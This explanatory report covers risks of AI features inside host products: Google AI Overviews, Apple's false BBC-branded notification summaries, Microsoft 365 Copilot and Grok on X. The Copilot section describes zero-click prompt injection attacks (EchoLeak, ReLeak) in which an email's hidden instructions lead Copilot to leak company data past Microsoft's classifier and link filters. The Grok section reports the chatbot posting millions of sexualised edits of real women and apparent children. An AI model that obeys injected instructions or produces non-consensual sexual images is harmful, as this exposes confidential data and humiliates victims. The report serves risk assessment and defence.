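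Pew also could not show that the overviews caused the difference in clicks. Overviews appear mostly for questions, and a person who asks a question may need only a one-sentence answer, with or without an overview. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved this problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in that group and in the unchanged control group either noticed no difference or were unsure.

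On searches that triggered an overview, showing it reduced clicks to outside websites by 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. The share of searches that led to no outside click was 72% with overviews and 54% without. Removing the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with Google or how easy they found it to get information.

Google argued in 2024 that the remaining clicks were of higher quality because people were more likely to stay on the page they reached. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long people stayed or how often they left immediately.

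### Trust in Google or a convenient answer?

People might skip the sources because they trust Google, or because the answer is right there and reads well. If the second is the reason, they would also skip the sources on an unfamiliar search engine. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same wrong answer in the same position, with Google's name on half the pages and an unfamiliar name on the rest. None of the experiments below did this, so they give only indirect evidence about trust in the host product.

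For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults text from real AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. They told some participants that AI had generated the text and others that it was an ordinary search result. People trusted the same text less, and were less willing to share it, when they believed it came from AI. The result for trust is fragile, since its statistical significance changed in one of the paper's checks, but the result for sharing held. This suggests that people's trust in search results does not automatically transfer in full to generated answers. However, the experiment depended on telling people that the text came from AI, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery suspect that many people who see overviews on Google do not realise a machine wrote them.

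The evidence for the effect of position is better. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock results pages on disputed health issues. AI summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved people's attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but position had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Agarwal and Sen found a similar pattern in real searches, where overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top. Google chose those positions, so the queries with overviews at the top may have differed in other ways too.

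In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered health questions using ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant. They gave fewer correct answers when the overview was wrong. The researchers note that earlier work found the same effect for featured snippets, which Google copied from web pages without a generative model. This suggests that fluent AI prose is not the whole explanation.

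People also accept convenient answers outside search engines. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) gave participants an AI assistant for answering questions about videos. When the assistant gave false but plausible answers, up to 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking the video. The rate was highest for long videos, where checking took the most effort. Participants' confidence hardly changed, averaging about 4.5 out of 5.

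Agarwal and Sen also asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI-generated information. If trust in AI explained the missing clicks, hiding the overviews should have had more effect on people with high trust. The effect was somewhat larger for them, but the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was clearly larger for people who felt comfortable using AI tools. Xu, Dash and colleagues did find that trust in AI made some of their summaries more persuasive. But both studies measured trust in AI rather than trust in Google.

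On this evidence, position and convenience probably explain more than Google's reputation does. If people were mistaking the overview for one of Google's older functions, a clear label would correct the mistake, but if they simply take the nearest answer, moving the overview down the page or leaving it out would help more. The chance that users act on a wrong answer, one of the factors in the expected-harm formula, therefore depends heavily on page layout, which Google controls.

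### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, began summarising notifications in October 2024 and reached the UK that December. When several alerts arrived from one app, the iPhone could replace them with a line or two under the app's icon. A small symbol marked the text as a summary. In June 2024, Apple had written that human graders rated 750 sampled responses for each of its summary features, and that the test material included single items and stacks of items.

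The BBC complained to Apple within days of the UK launch. Apple's summary of three BBC News alerts began with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, then in custody over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. In November, another summary, shown under the name of The New York Times, had announced the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant.

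The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature. In early January 2025 Apple said it would release an update to make clearer which text was a summary. By then the BBC Sport app had appeared to report that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final, and the BBC's name had also appeared on a false claim that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software on 16 January, and in the public version later that month. The same update put the remaining summaries in italics.

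The feature returned for news in iOS 26, which Apple released in September 2025. Users now choose which categories of app to summarise. The news option has a warning that a summary may change the meaning of a headline and that people should verify the information.

The trust transfer in Apple's summaries was unusual because the trust belonged to a third party. A reader who believed the alert about Mangione was probably relying on the BBC's reputation, not Apple's. The BBC had not agreed to the summaries, could not see them before readers did, and could not correct them. A threat model for such a feature has to include the organisations whose names appear beside the generated text, even if they are neither customers nor partners.

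Ordinary tests of summary quality can miss false summaries like these. An alert already condenses an article, so it leaves out context that a model would need to avoid a mistake. A grader might also give a decent score to a summary that gets two stories out of three right, even though the third is a false report of a suicide attempt under a news organisation's name. Apple did not publish how many false summaries its phones displayed, and the public cases do not show how many readers believed them.

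Being the host helped Apple end the problem, because it could switch off summaries for a whole category of apps with one software update and leave them on for group chats, where a mistake usually matters less. It did so about five weeks after the BBC complained.

### The same error in a chatbot

Chatbots also make mistakes about the news and attribute them to real news organisations. In a study published in 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. Releasing the feature as a separate product would therefore not have protected the BBC from false attribution.

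If a chatbot had made the same error about Mangione, different people would have seen it, and they would have understood it differently. Someone who asks a chatbot about him knows that a chatbot is answering and can ask where the claim comes from. The iPhone users had not asked anything, and the false statement appeared where they were used to reading the BBC's own words.

But people who choose to open a chatbot do not necessarily check its answers more carefully. Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed the chatbot's wrong advice. Agarwal and Sen also switched a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of Search. That group clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people who used ordinary Google with overviews. Many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found a way around it, so the comparison is only suggestive,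 but it gives no reason to think that a chat window makes people look at sources more.

Google's search system may also make the answers better than a chatbot's. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a 2025 evaluation of language models with web access in which sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the statements, compared with 11% in their own audit. The two studies used different questions and standards, so the size of the gap means little, but Google has a very good index to choose pages from. The main difference from a standalone release is probably that overviews reach people who would never have asked a chatbot about their liver test.

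### Do links and labels help?

Apple responded to errors in its news summaries partly by putting the summaries in italics and adding a warning, and Google notes under its AI Overviews that AI can make mistakes. The evidence on whether such measures work is mixed.

Links can help people who are trying to get an answer right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether a chatbot's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. However, Li and Aral found that links raised trust in AI search results by the same amount whether they were valid or broken. These findings are compatible because a link helps people who open it but also reassures people who don't. In Pew's data, people opened a cited source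 on only 1% of visits.

Telling users to verify everything is unrealistic. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research that found claims worth checking in almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations, so users have to decide which claims to check. A warning that looks the same on every summary doesn't help them decide.

More specific warnings can lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. When the display gave one level of uncertainty for the whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. When it showed uncertainty about the individual relations in an answer, they clicked links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. With no display, or with one that marked uncertainty word by word, they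 did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones.

A company might hesitate to use such a display because it makes the product look less reliable. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting uncertainty lowered trust and willingness to share even when some of the highlighting showed high confidence. Even with the better displays, study participants left about half or more of the wrong answers unchecked, and people glancing at a phone may check fewer.

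## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an assistant that reads a company's mail and files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office software, which includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, the mail program Outlook and the chat and meeting app Teams. It works with material that a company keeps private, whereas Google and Apple generated text from pages and alerts that other people had already published. It is a different product from the consumer chatbot that Microsoft also sells under the name Copilot.

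Employees have good reasons to trust the software that Copilot is built into. Their employer chose it, they already keep their work in it, and Copilot can answer questions using their company's documents.

### How Copilot finds its material

An employee types a request in Word, Outlook or another program. Before the request reaches the model, Copilot adds company data that seems relevant, a step called grounding. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* points out that the user does not see this addition. The data comes through Microsoft Graph, which connects Microsoft's programs to a company's mail, calendars, chats and files. Microsoft explains in a training course that Copilot combines what it retrieves with the user's current work and the conversation so far. This is retrieval-augmented generation again, using a company's records instead of the web.

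Suppose a manager asks what a supplier has promised to deliver. Copilot might retrieve four of the supplier's emails, a contract and the notes of a meeting. The model then receives a single text containing the manager's request and several pages written by someone outside the company.

Microsoft 365 provides some protection for the company's data. According to Microsoft, the request, the retrieved data and the answer all stay within the Microsoft 365 service, and Microsoft does not use them to train its foundation models. A company's administrators can also search Copilot's conversation history and schedule its deletion. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal account on a public chatbot bypasses these controls.

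### Inherited permissions

Copilot shows an employee only data the employee already has permission to view. It uses the same access controls as Microsoft's other office services, so a company does not have to set its restrictions again. If a new assistant had its own access list, administrators could make mistakes in that list too.

But the permissions may already be wrong. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when an organisation introduces Copilot. The causes it lists include files shared with a group called "everyone except external users" and files without sensitivity labels, which tell the software how to protect them. An employee might share a spreadsheet with everyone in the company because it's quicker than naming the three colleagues who need it. If the file sits in an obscure folder, other employees probably won't open it for years.

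Copilot makes files that are shared too widely much easier to find. Suppose 5,000 employees have permission to open a salary spreadsheet, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of coming across it in a normal year. On average, one person finds it. If one employee in 50 asks Copilot about pay and it retrieves the spreadsheet, 100 people see the figures, some of whom may not have been looking for anyone's salary. In this invented example, exposure grows a hundredfold while the permissions stay the same.

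Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot is working as designed and that the problem comes from companies' years of neglect. It argues that they should tidy up permissions and ownership rather than treat the problem as a matter of AI governance. That remedy is right, but the account of the risk is less convincing, because being hard to find had given the files weak protection, which Copilot removed. This is a combination risk, since the model has no files of its own and the old file store had no tool that could find a badly labelled spreadsheet from a casual question.

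Correcting every permission in a large company could take years. Petri recommends first keeping Copilot away from the obvious high-risk areas and then looking for the less obvious problems. Microsoft sells tools for both jobs. One reports how many people can open each site, counting anyone in several groups only once. Others limit which sites Copilot can draw on or restrict a site to chosen users.

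Much of the assessment therefore falls to the customer, because Microsoft can test whether Copilot respects permissions, but only the customer can judge whether those permissions make sense. Microsoft's deployment guide has three phases (pilot, deploy and operate) and marks the pilot as optional. A customer that skips the pilot may not learn that its files are overshared until an employee reads one.

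### Instructions inside an email

Permissions control what an employee can see. They give less protection when an outsider can influence what the assistant does with the employee's access.

An indirect prompt injection can hide instructions in any outside material that the application adds to the model's prompt, such as an email, a web page or a document. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish this attack from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its own safety rules. An injected instruction can be one that the model would normally follow. For example, "Find the latest contract and include its main terms" is a reasonable request from an employee, and is harmful only if a stranger wrote it.

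The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its material in the same form. In the supplier example, the manager's question and the supplier's emails are both ordinary text. Software can mark where each passage begins, but the model still has to interpret the marks and may get them wrong.

The programmer Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make a system dangerous: it can read private data, it takes in text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. He had already seen attacks that exploit this combination in about a dozen products. The table compares a mail program and a simple chatbot with an assistant that combines the two.

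| | Mail program | Chatbot without tools | Assistant in the mail program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in strangers' text | Yes | Only if the user supplies it | Yes |
| Can read private data | Yes | Only what the user supplies | Yes |
| Can send data out | Yes | Hardly | Yes, unless restrictions work |
| Follows instructions in text | No | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary mail program meets all three of Willison's conditions and is safe from this attack only because it does not follow instructions. The chatbot does follow instructions, but it has little data to steal and hardly any way to send it out. Natanzi and Tang likewise write that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

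Inherited permissions do not stop the attack, because Copilot is acting for an employee who is allowed to open the contract. The access check correctly confirms that the employee can read the file but does not establish who wanted it. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, using a flaw the team named EchoLeak. The company's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot worked. An attacker only had to send an email. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the recipient did not have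 to open an attachment or click anything.

The attack could have exposed anything in the model's context, which is all the text the model was processing. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* lists the chat history, material Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. If an employee had been using Copilot to prepare a takeover bid, the attack could have exposed the substance of the bid.

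Microsoft already had this kind of attack in its threat model. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack evaded a classifier Microsoft uses to recognise injected instructions and got around a step that removes links from answers. Gruss said that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points. The weak assumption was that a series of imperfect barriers would be enough, since an attacker can look for a way past each one and then combine them.

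GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from NIST. Much of the gap comes from one item on the scoring form, which covers whether a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's boundary. Microsoft thought it did, but NIST disagreed. Microsoft also recorded a small risk that an attacker could alter data. The form was designed for flaws in identifiable components, and the boundary is hard to locate when the flaw comes from joining a model to a mailbox.

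Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected. It is in the best position to know because it runs Copilot on its own servers, but outsiders have little means of checking. The catalogue entry also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made three days after the flaw became public. It recorded no exploitation, but an assessment made so soon is weak evidence about the preceding months. Aim Labs thought most organisations using Copilot had very likely been at risk because of its default settings.

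The repair took about five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found related problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft completed the patch that month, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind and gave as one reason the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. A company may know about a type of attack and still have nobody clearly responsible for handling it, particularly if separate teams look after the mail service, the model and the page that displays the answer.

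Here the host did have an advantage, because Microsoft could repair the service for every customer at once without customers having to install anything. In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft mentioned further layers of protection but did not explain how the fix worked.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak

Microsoft has since confirmed similar flaws. On 4 June 2026 it published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a short record of a flaw it had already repaired and that, according to the record, nobody had exploited. The Next Web identifies the flaw as SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis found in Copilot's search function. One click on a specially made link could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files.

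The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address. Employees learn to check the address before they click, and security software does much the same, so both were likely to accept the link. This is also trust transfer, because the reputation of Microsoft's website made an attacker's request look safe.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" but scored it only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. It also recorded that SearchLeak did not cross a component boundary, although it had recorded that EchoLeak did. A risk manager who ranked these flaws by score alone might put SearchLeak well down the list, even though it and EchoLeak exposed similar data.

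*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, described three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in September 2025. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all three attacks began with an email the victim never had to open. The next time the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions. Data could then leave through image loading, documents Copilot had created, or a tool that runs code.

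Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the one in the code tool on 17 September and the other two in mid-November, taking less time over each than it had over EchoLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers, but it complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The evidence at least partly supports this, because Microsoft's protections against injected instructions did not stop any of the three attacks.

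The most useful detail in ReLeak for anyone assessing a product is how data could leak. Pictures, finished documents and working code make an assistant more helpful, but in ReLeak each created a new way for data to get out. A team that adds a feature to an assistant has to check whether the feature can contact anything outside the company, even if the model and the permissions have not changed since the last review.

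### The same model in a separate chatbot

If Microsoft had offered the same model only in a separate chat window, with no connection to company data, an employee could still have pasted in a document with hidden instructions. But the attacker would have had to get the employee to do that, and could have stolen only what was in the conversation. Aim Labs says that in earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or the attacker could extract only certain data. The separate chatbot also could not have retrieved the overshared salary spreadsheet from its obscure folder.

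Many companies now connect separate chatbots to their files. Microsoft has compared Copilot with business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that can read files in SharePoint, its document storage service. When ChatGPT or Gemini works from a synchronised copy of the files, it applies the permissions that were in force at the last synchronisation. If an administrator closes a file to most employees at noon, the chatbot may keep using the morning's permissions until the next synchronisation. Microsoft sells Copilot, but this difference from Copilot follows from how synchronisation works.

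A connected chatbot can also meet all three of Willison's conditions. Gruss expected that similar attacks could work on other companies' agents and on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking assistants to other software. The risk of data theft therefore depends more on what the assistant is connected to than on whether it has its own website. However, someone has to decide to connect a separate chatbot to the company's mail, while Copilot reads the mail as part of its normal setup.

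### What the defences cost

The attack needs three conditions, so a designer can try to prevent it by removing any one of them. An office assistant needs private data to be useful, although a company can limit how much of it Copilot reaches. Most proposals therefore deal with strangers' text or with the ways data can leave.

The software can keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Natanzi and Tang list several methods, including labels that record where each passage came from, lists of approved sources, and filters on what the assistant retrieves. A strict version would let the assistant summarise outside text but never act on it. This would stop many attacks, but it would also prevent some useful work. If the supplier writes "please send the revised order to our new warehouse", the manager may want Copilot to do that.

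A company can go further and configure Copilot to ignore external email, an option that Aim Labs mentions. That might suit a research laboratory, but a sales team would lose Copilot's help with the emails where it needs it most. Text from outside emails can also still reach Copilot when employees copy it into internal documents, where it looks like the company's own.

Designers can instead restrict outgoing channels, for example by blocking images from outside addresses, removing external links and cutting the code tool off from the internet. These rules do not depend on how well the model understands an email, but they make answers plainer and may make some harder to check. Links to sources can help people catch a wrong answer, so removing them all to prevent data theft may increase over-reliance. Allowing links only to the company's own files would be a sensible compromise.

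Lists of trusted addresses are not enough, however. Faisal reports that in two of the ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's own services made the outside contact, by fetching an image in one and processing a file in the other. The tool in the third attack was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers bypassed that restriction. Closing a channel therefore requires checking every service that handles the assistant's output.

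The assistant can also ask for approval before it acts. This works best for rare actions with clear consequences, such as sending a message to a new address or deleting a folder. If it asks twenty times a day, people will start to approve requests without reading them. Approval would also have done little against EchoLeak, because the employee saw no recognisable action to approve. The software would have had to ask before any outside contact, including loading a picture, and few people could judge such a request.

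Natanzi and Tang warn that separate defences "rarely compose", so a system can be insecure even if each defence works well by itself. EchoLeak is an example. An assessment has to test whether an attacker can use an incoming email to get data out of the company, as well as whether each filter does well on its own test set.

### Can a better model solve the problem?

According to Gruss, EchoLeak arose because the model handled trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process". He compared the model to a person who follows every instruction he reads. He thought the problem could be fixed by models that better distinguish instructions from data, or by mandatory limits in the applications around them.

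The argument for solving the problem in the model is that this would address the cause. Each restriction on Copilot's output blocks one way for data to leak, and Microsoft keeps adding features that may create others. A model that never followed instructions from a stranger's email would protect all of those features, including ones not yet designed. Companies could then give assistants more freedom without exposing more data.

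There is often no correct way to sort the text into information and instructions. Programmers have a good defence against a related attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a field meant for a name. They send their own command separately from whatever was typed, so the database never treats the typed text as a command. An email cannot be divided this way. The supplier's sentence about the new warehouse is both information for the manager and an instruction, and whether Copilot should act on it depends on what the manager wants and whether the supplier really sent it.

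The other difficulty is reliability. Training can make a model less likely to follow injected instructions, but an attacker can try again. If a model wrongly follows a fraction *m* of malicious emails, and an attacker sends *n* different ones, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

provided that the attempts succeed or fail independently. A model that resisted 99.9% of such emails would do very well in most tests. Against 1,000 attempts, it would still fail at least once with a probability of about 63%. The attempts may not be independent in practice, but this doesn't necessarily favour the defender, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise on it, and send only the email that worked.

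Despite these objections, making the model more resistant to injections is worthwhile because it makes attacks harder and reduces thefts. But a company cannot treat that resistance as a guarantee, as it would a working access control. A limit that holds even when the model is fooled protects confidential data better. Assessors should assume that some email will eventually fool the model, and work out how much data an attacker could steal with it.

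## Grok on X: an image editor inside a social network

The attacks on Copilot took experts months of work, but a user could misuse Grok, a chatbot inside the social network X, just by posting a short request. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned X at the time. X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to people's posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Grok also has its own public account, which users can address in a reply as they would a person.

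In late December 2025 Musk announced a feature that let people edit images on X with one click, and on 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's account with requests to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the women were actresses or musicians, and others seemed to be ordinary users. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

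### What the network supplied

Someone who wants to alter a photograph with a separate image editor has to find it, save it, upload it, describe the change, download the result and post it somewhere. On X, the photograph was already there, and the request could be one line in a reply. Grok published the altered picture itself, so the person asking didn't need an audience of their own. If the request was a reply to the victim's post, the picture appeared in the same conversation, where she and her followers could see it. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January about a sexualised image of herself.

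People who post photographs on a social network expect others to look at them, and may also expect rude comments. But someone who posted a holiday picture in 2023 had no reason to expect that a stranger could later use the network's own chatbot to edit it so that she appeared undressed. The relevant trust here was the victims' trust in X as a place to show pictures, since many of them may never have used Grok.

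Over-reliance played almost no part in this harm. A false AI Overview hurts people when someone believes it, but these pictures could humiliate a woman even though everyone could see that Grok's account had posted them, so labeling them as AI-made would have done little to protect her.

This was only partly a combination risk. A model that will undress a real person in an image on request is dangerous in any app, and xAI could have found this by testing the model alone. But such a test would not have shown how many people would try it after seeing others do it, or that the victims would receive the results.

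X also had information that could have made the feature safer. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has consented to an edit, but X had a record of which account had posted the picture and which account was requesting the change. It could have let people edit only pictures posted from their own accounts. That would have stopped people from editing strangers' posted pictures with a one-line request, though someone could still have uploaded a classmate's photograph.

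X may have had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the previous four days had seen the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and his claim does not show how much of the engagement they caused.

### How many images

The best-known estimate is in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online abuse. Musk sued the centre in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The New York Times made a separate estimate, so the general finding does not depend on the centre alone.

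| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images from Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

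Both teams used AI models to classify the pictures. The newspaper checked a selection by hand and described its estimate as conservative. The centre counted any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids.

The 3 million figure counts pictures, not victims. The centre did not collect the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether the person in a picture had consented, or whether the original was already sexualised. The figure would include a picture of an adult who had asked to see themselves in swimwear. The centre also could not separate edited photographs from pictures that Grok had generated from scratch.

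The centre found 101 sexualised images of people who were likely to be children, 0.5% of its sample, and extrapolated this to 23,338 images over the 11 days. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Reviewers checked by hand that the person depicted was clearly under 18. The centre describes these as sexualised images that "appear to depict children" and says its researchers took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, by the legal researcher Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), goes further than the centre and puts all 23,000 images in that category.

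*Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk, in his reply, denied being aware that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images". A picture of a child in a bikini would not contradict that denial, but the centre would count it. The article is about a lawsuit in which an abuse survivor alleges that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images.

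### What X changed, and when

X first concentrated on the people making the requests. At the start of January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to the Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It then restricted the feature in two steps:

- on 8 January, or 9 January by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's account, X limited image generation through Grok on the network to paying users;
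- on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to paying users too, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* notes.

A simple formula separates what these steps did:

views of abusive images = requests × share that Grok fulfils × people who see each image

The formula leaves out severity, since one picture shown to a girl's classmates may hurt her more than a thousand views by strangers. But it shows that the payment rule reduced the number of requests, and the 14 January rule reduced the share that Grok fulfilled. Neither rule changed the third factor, because Grok still publicly posted everything it made through its public account. X could have lowered that factor by having Grok send each result privately to the person who requested it.

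Conger and colleagues found that the first step significantly reduced the number of images. After the second step, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A rule about particular clothes is easy to get around because a user can ask for the next most revealing garment.

Punishing users afterwards also did little for people whose pictures were already online. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that some images remained available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. X's own chatbot account had posted the pictures, which weakens the common excuse that removal is slow because illegal material is hard to find among users' posts.

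The problem continued in some form for months. In September, Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported a finding by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that Grok was still generating banned content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Neither article gives a rate, so the findings show that the safeguards could fail but not how often.

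Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026, alleging that Grok's safeguards were intentionally weak to attract users. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), X replied that people who tried to make sexual material involving minors had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened protections. Some users probably did try to get around safeguards, but this does not convincingly explain the wider episode, because the change of 14 January stopped a kind of request about adults that Grok had been fulfilling openly.

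xAI also sends reports to the US centre that collects tips about child sexual abuse material. According to the centre, these almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless. A host's knowledge of its users only helps to catch offenders if the company passes it on.

### What the Digital Services Act required

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population uses each month. X is one of them. Article 34 requires such a company to assess the systemic risks that come from "the design or functioning of their service and its related systems", or from the way people use it. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the risks that the law names, which include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being.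 Under Article 35 the company must then reduce the risks it has found. (This is a different Article 35 from the one in the UK GDPR that governed Snap's assessment of My AI.)

The company repeats the assessment every year. It must also assess a new function before launch if the function is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. This second duty matters more for integrations, because a yearly report can miss a feature that arrives in December and causes harm within days. But the platform itself first judges whether its feature meets that threshold, much as Snap's own risk rating determined whether it had to consult the ICO. An image editor that works on other people's photographs and publishes the result seems to meet it easily.

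On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Digital Services Act. The investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok's functions on X, and whether it sent the Commission a special report on them before launch (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised". On the same day it extended an older investigation of X's recommender system, which chooses the posts people see, to include X's plan to base that system on Grok.

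As of early December 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision on Grok. Its €120 million fine against X a year earlier was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers. The compliance plan it approved in July 2026, covered in MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), appears to concern that earlier decision.

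Ten months is not unusually long for such a case. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach its preliminary view on scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But ten months is far too long for someone whose picture is circulating. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices.

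Other cases suggest what the Commission expects of a risk assessment. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. It called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. Sarah K (2026) concludes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the Commission now wants evidence specific to each service. This is a stricter test than the ICO applied to Snap.

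### Which services must an assessment cover?

X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One acknowledged that people who share child sexual abuse material work hard to evade controls, but still classed the spread of that material as a "low risk item". The reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform, which does little for a child who appears in someone else's picture.

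Whether the omission broke the law depends partly on whether X had to cover Grok in its assessment. Vergnolle examined the technical and legal links between the two and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system". The DSA covers both, so on her reading X had to include Grok either way.

X's statements in January and November 2026 dealt with users' conduct and Grok's safeguards. Vergnolle mentions no explanation from X for leaving Grok out of the reports. X could defend the omission by arguing that Grok is a separate product from a separate company, with its own website and app. It could also point out that the one-click editor arrived only in December 2025, so earlier reports could not have assessed it.

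The first defence would make the duty easy to avoid, because a platform could move any risky function into a sister company while users still found it in the same place. Snap's final assessment of My AI covered what OpenAI and Microsoft did with users' messages, although neither company belongs to Snap. The argument about timing is better, but it only excuses omitting the new editor, not image generation, which X had offered through Grok since 2024. The duty to assess a critical function before launch exists for features that come between annual reports.

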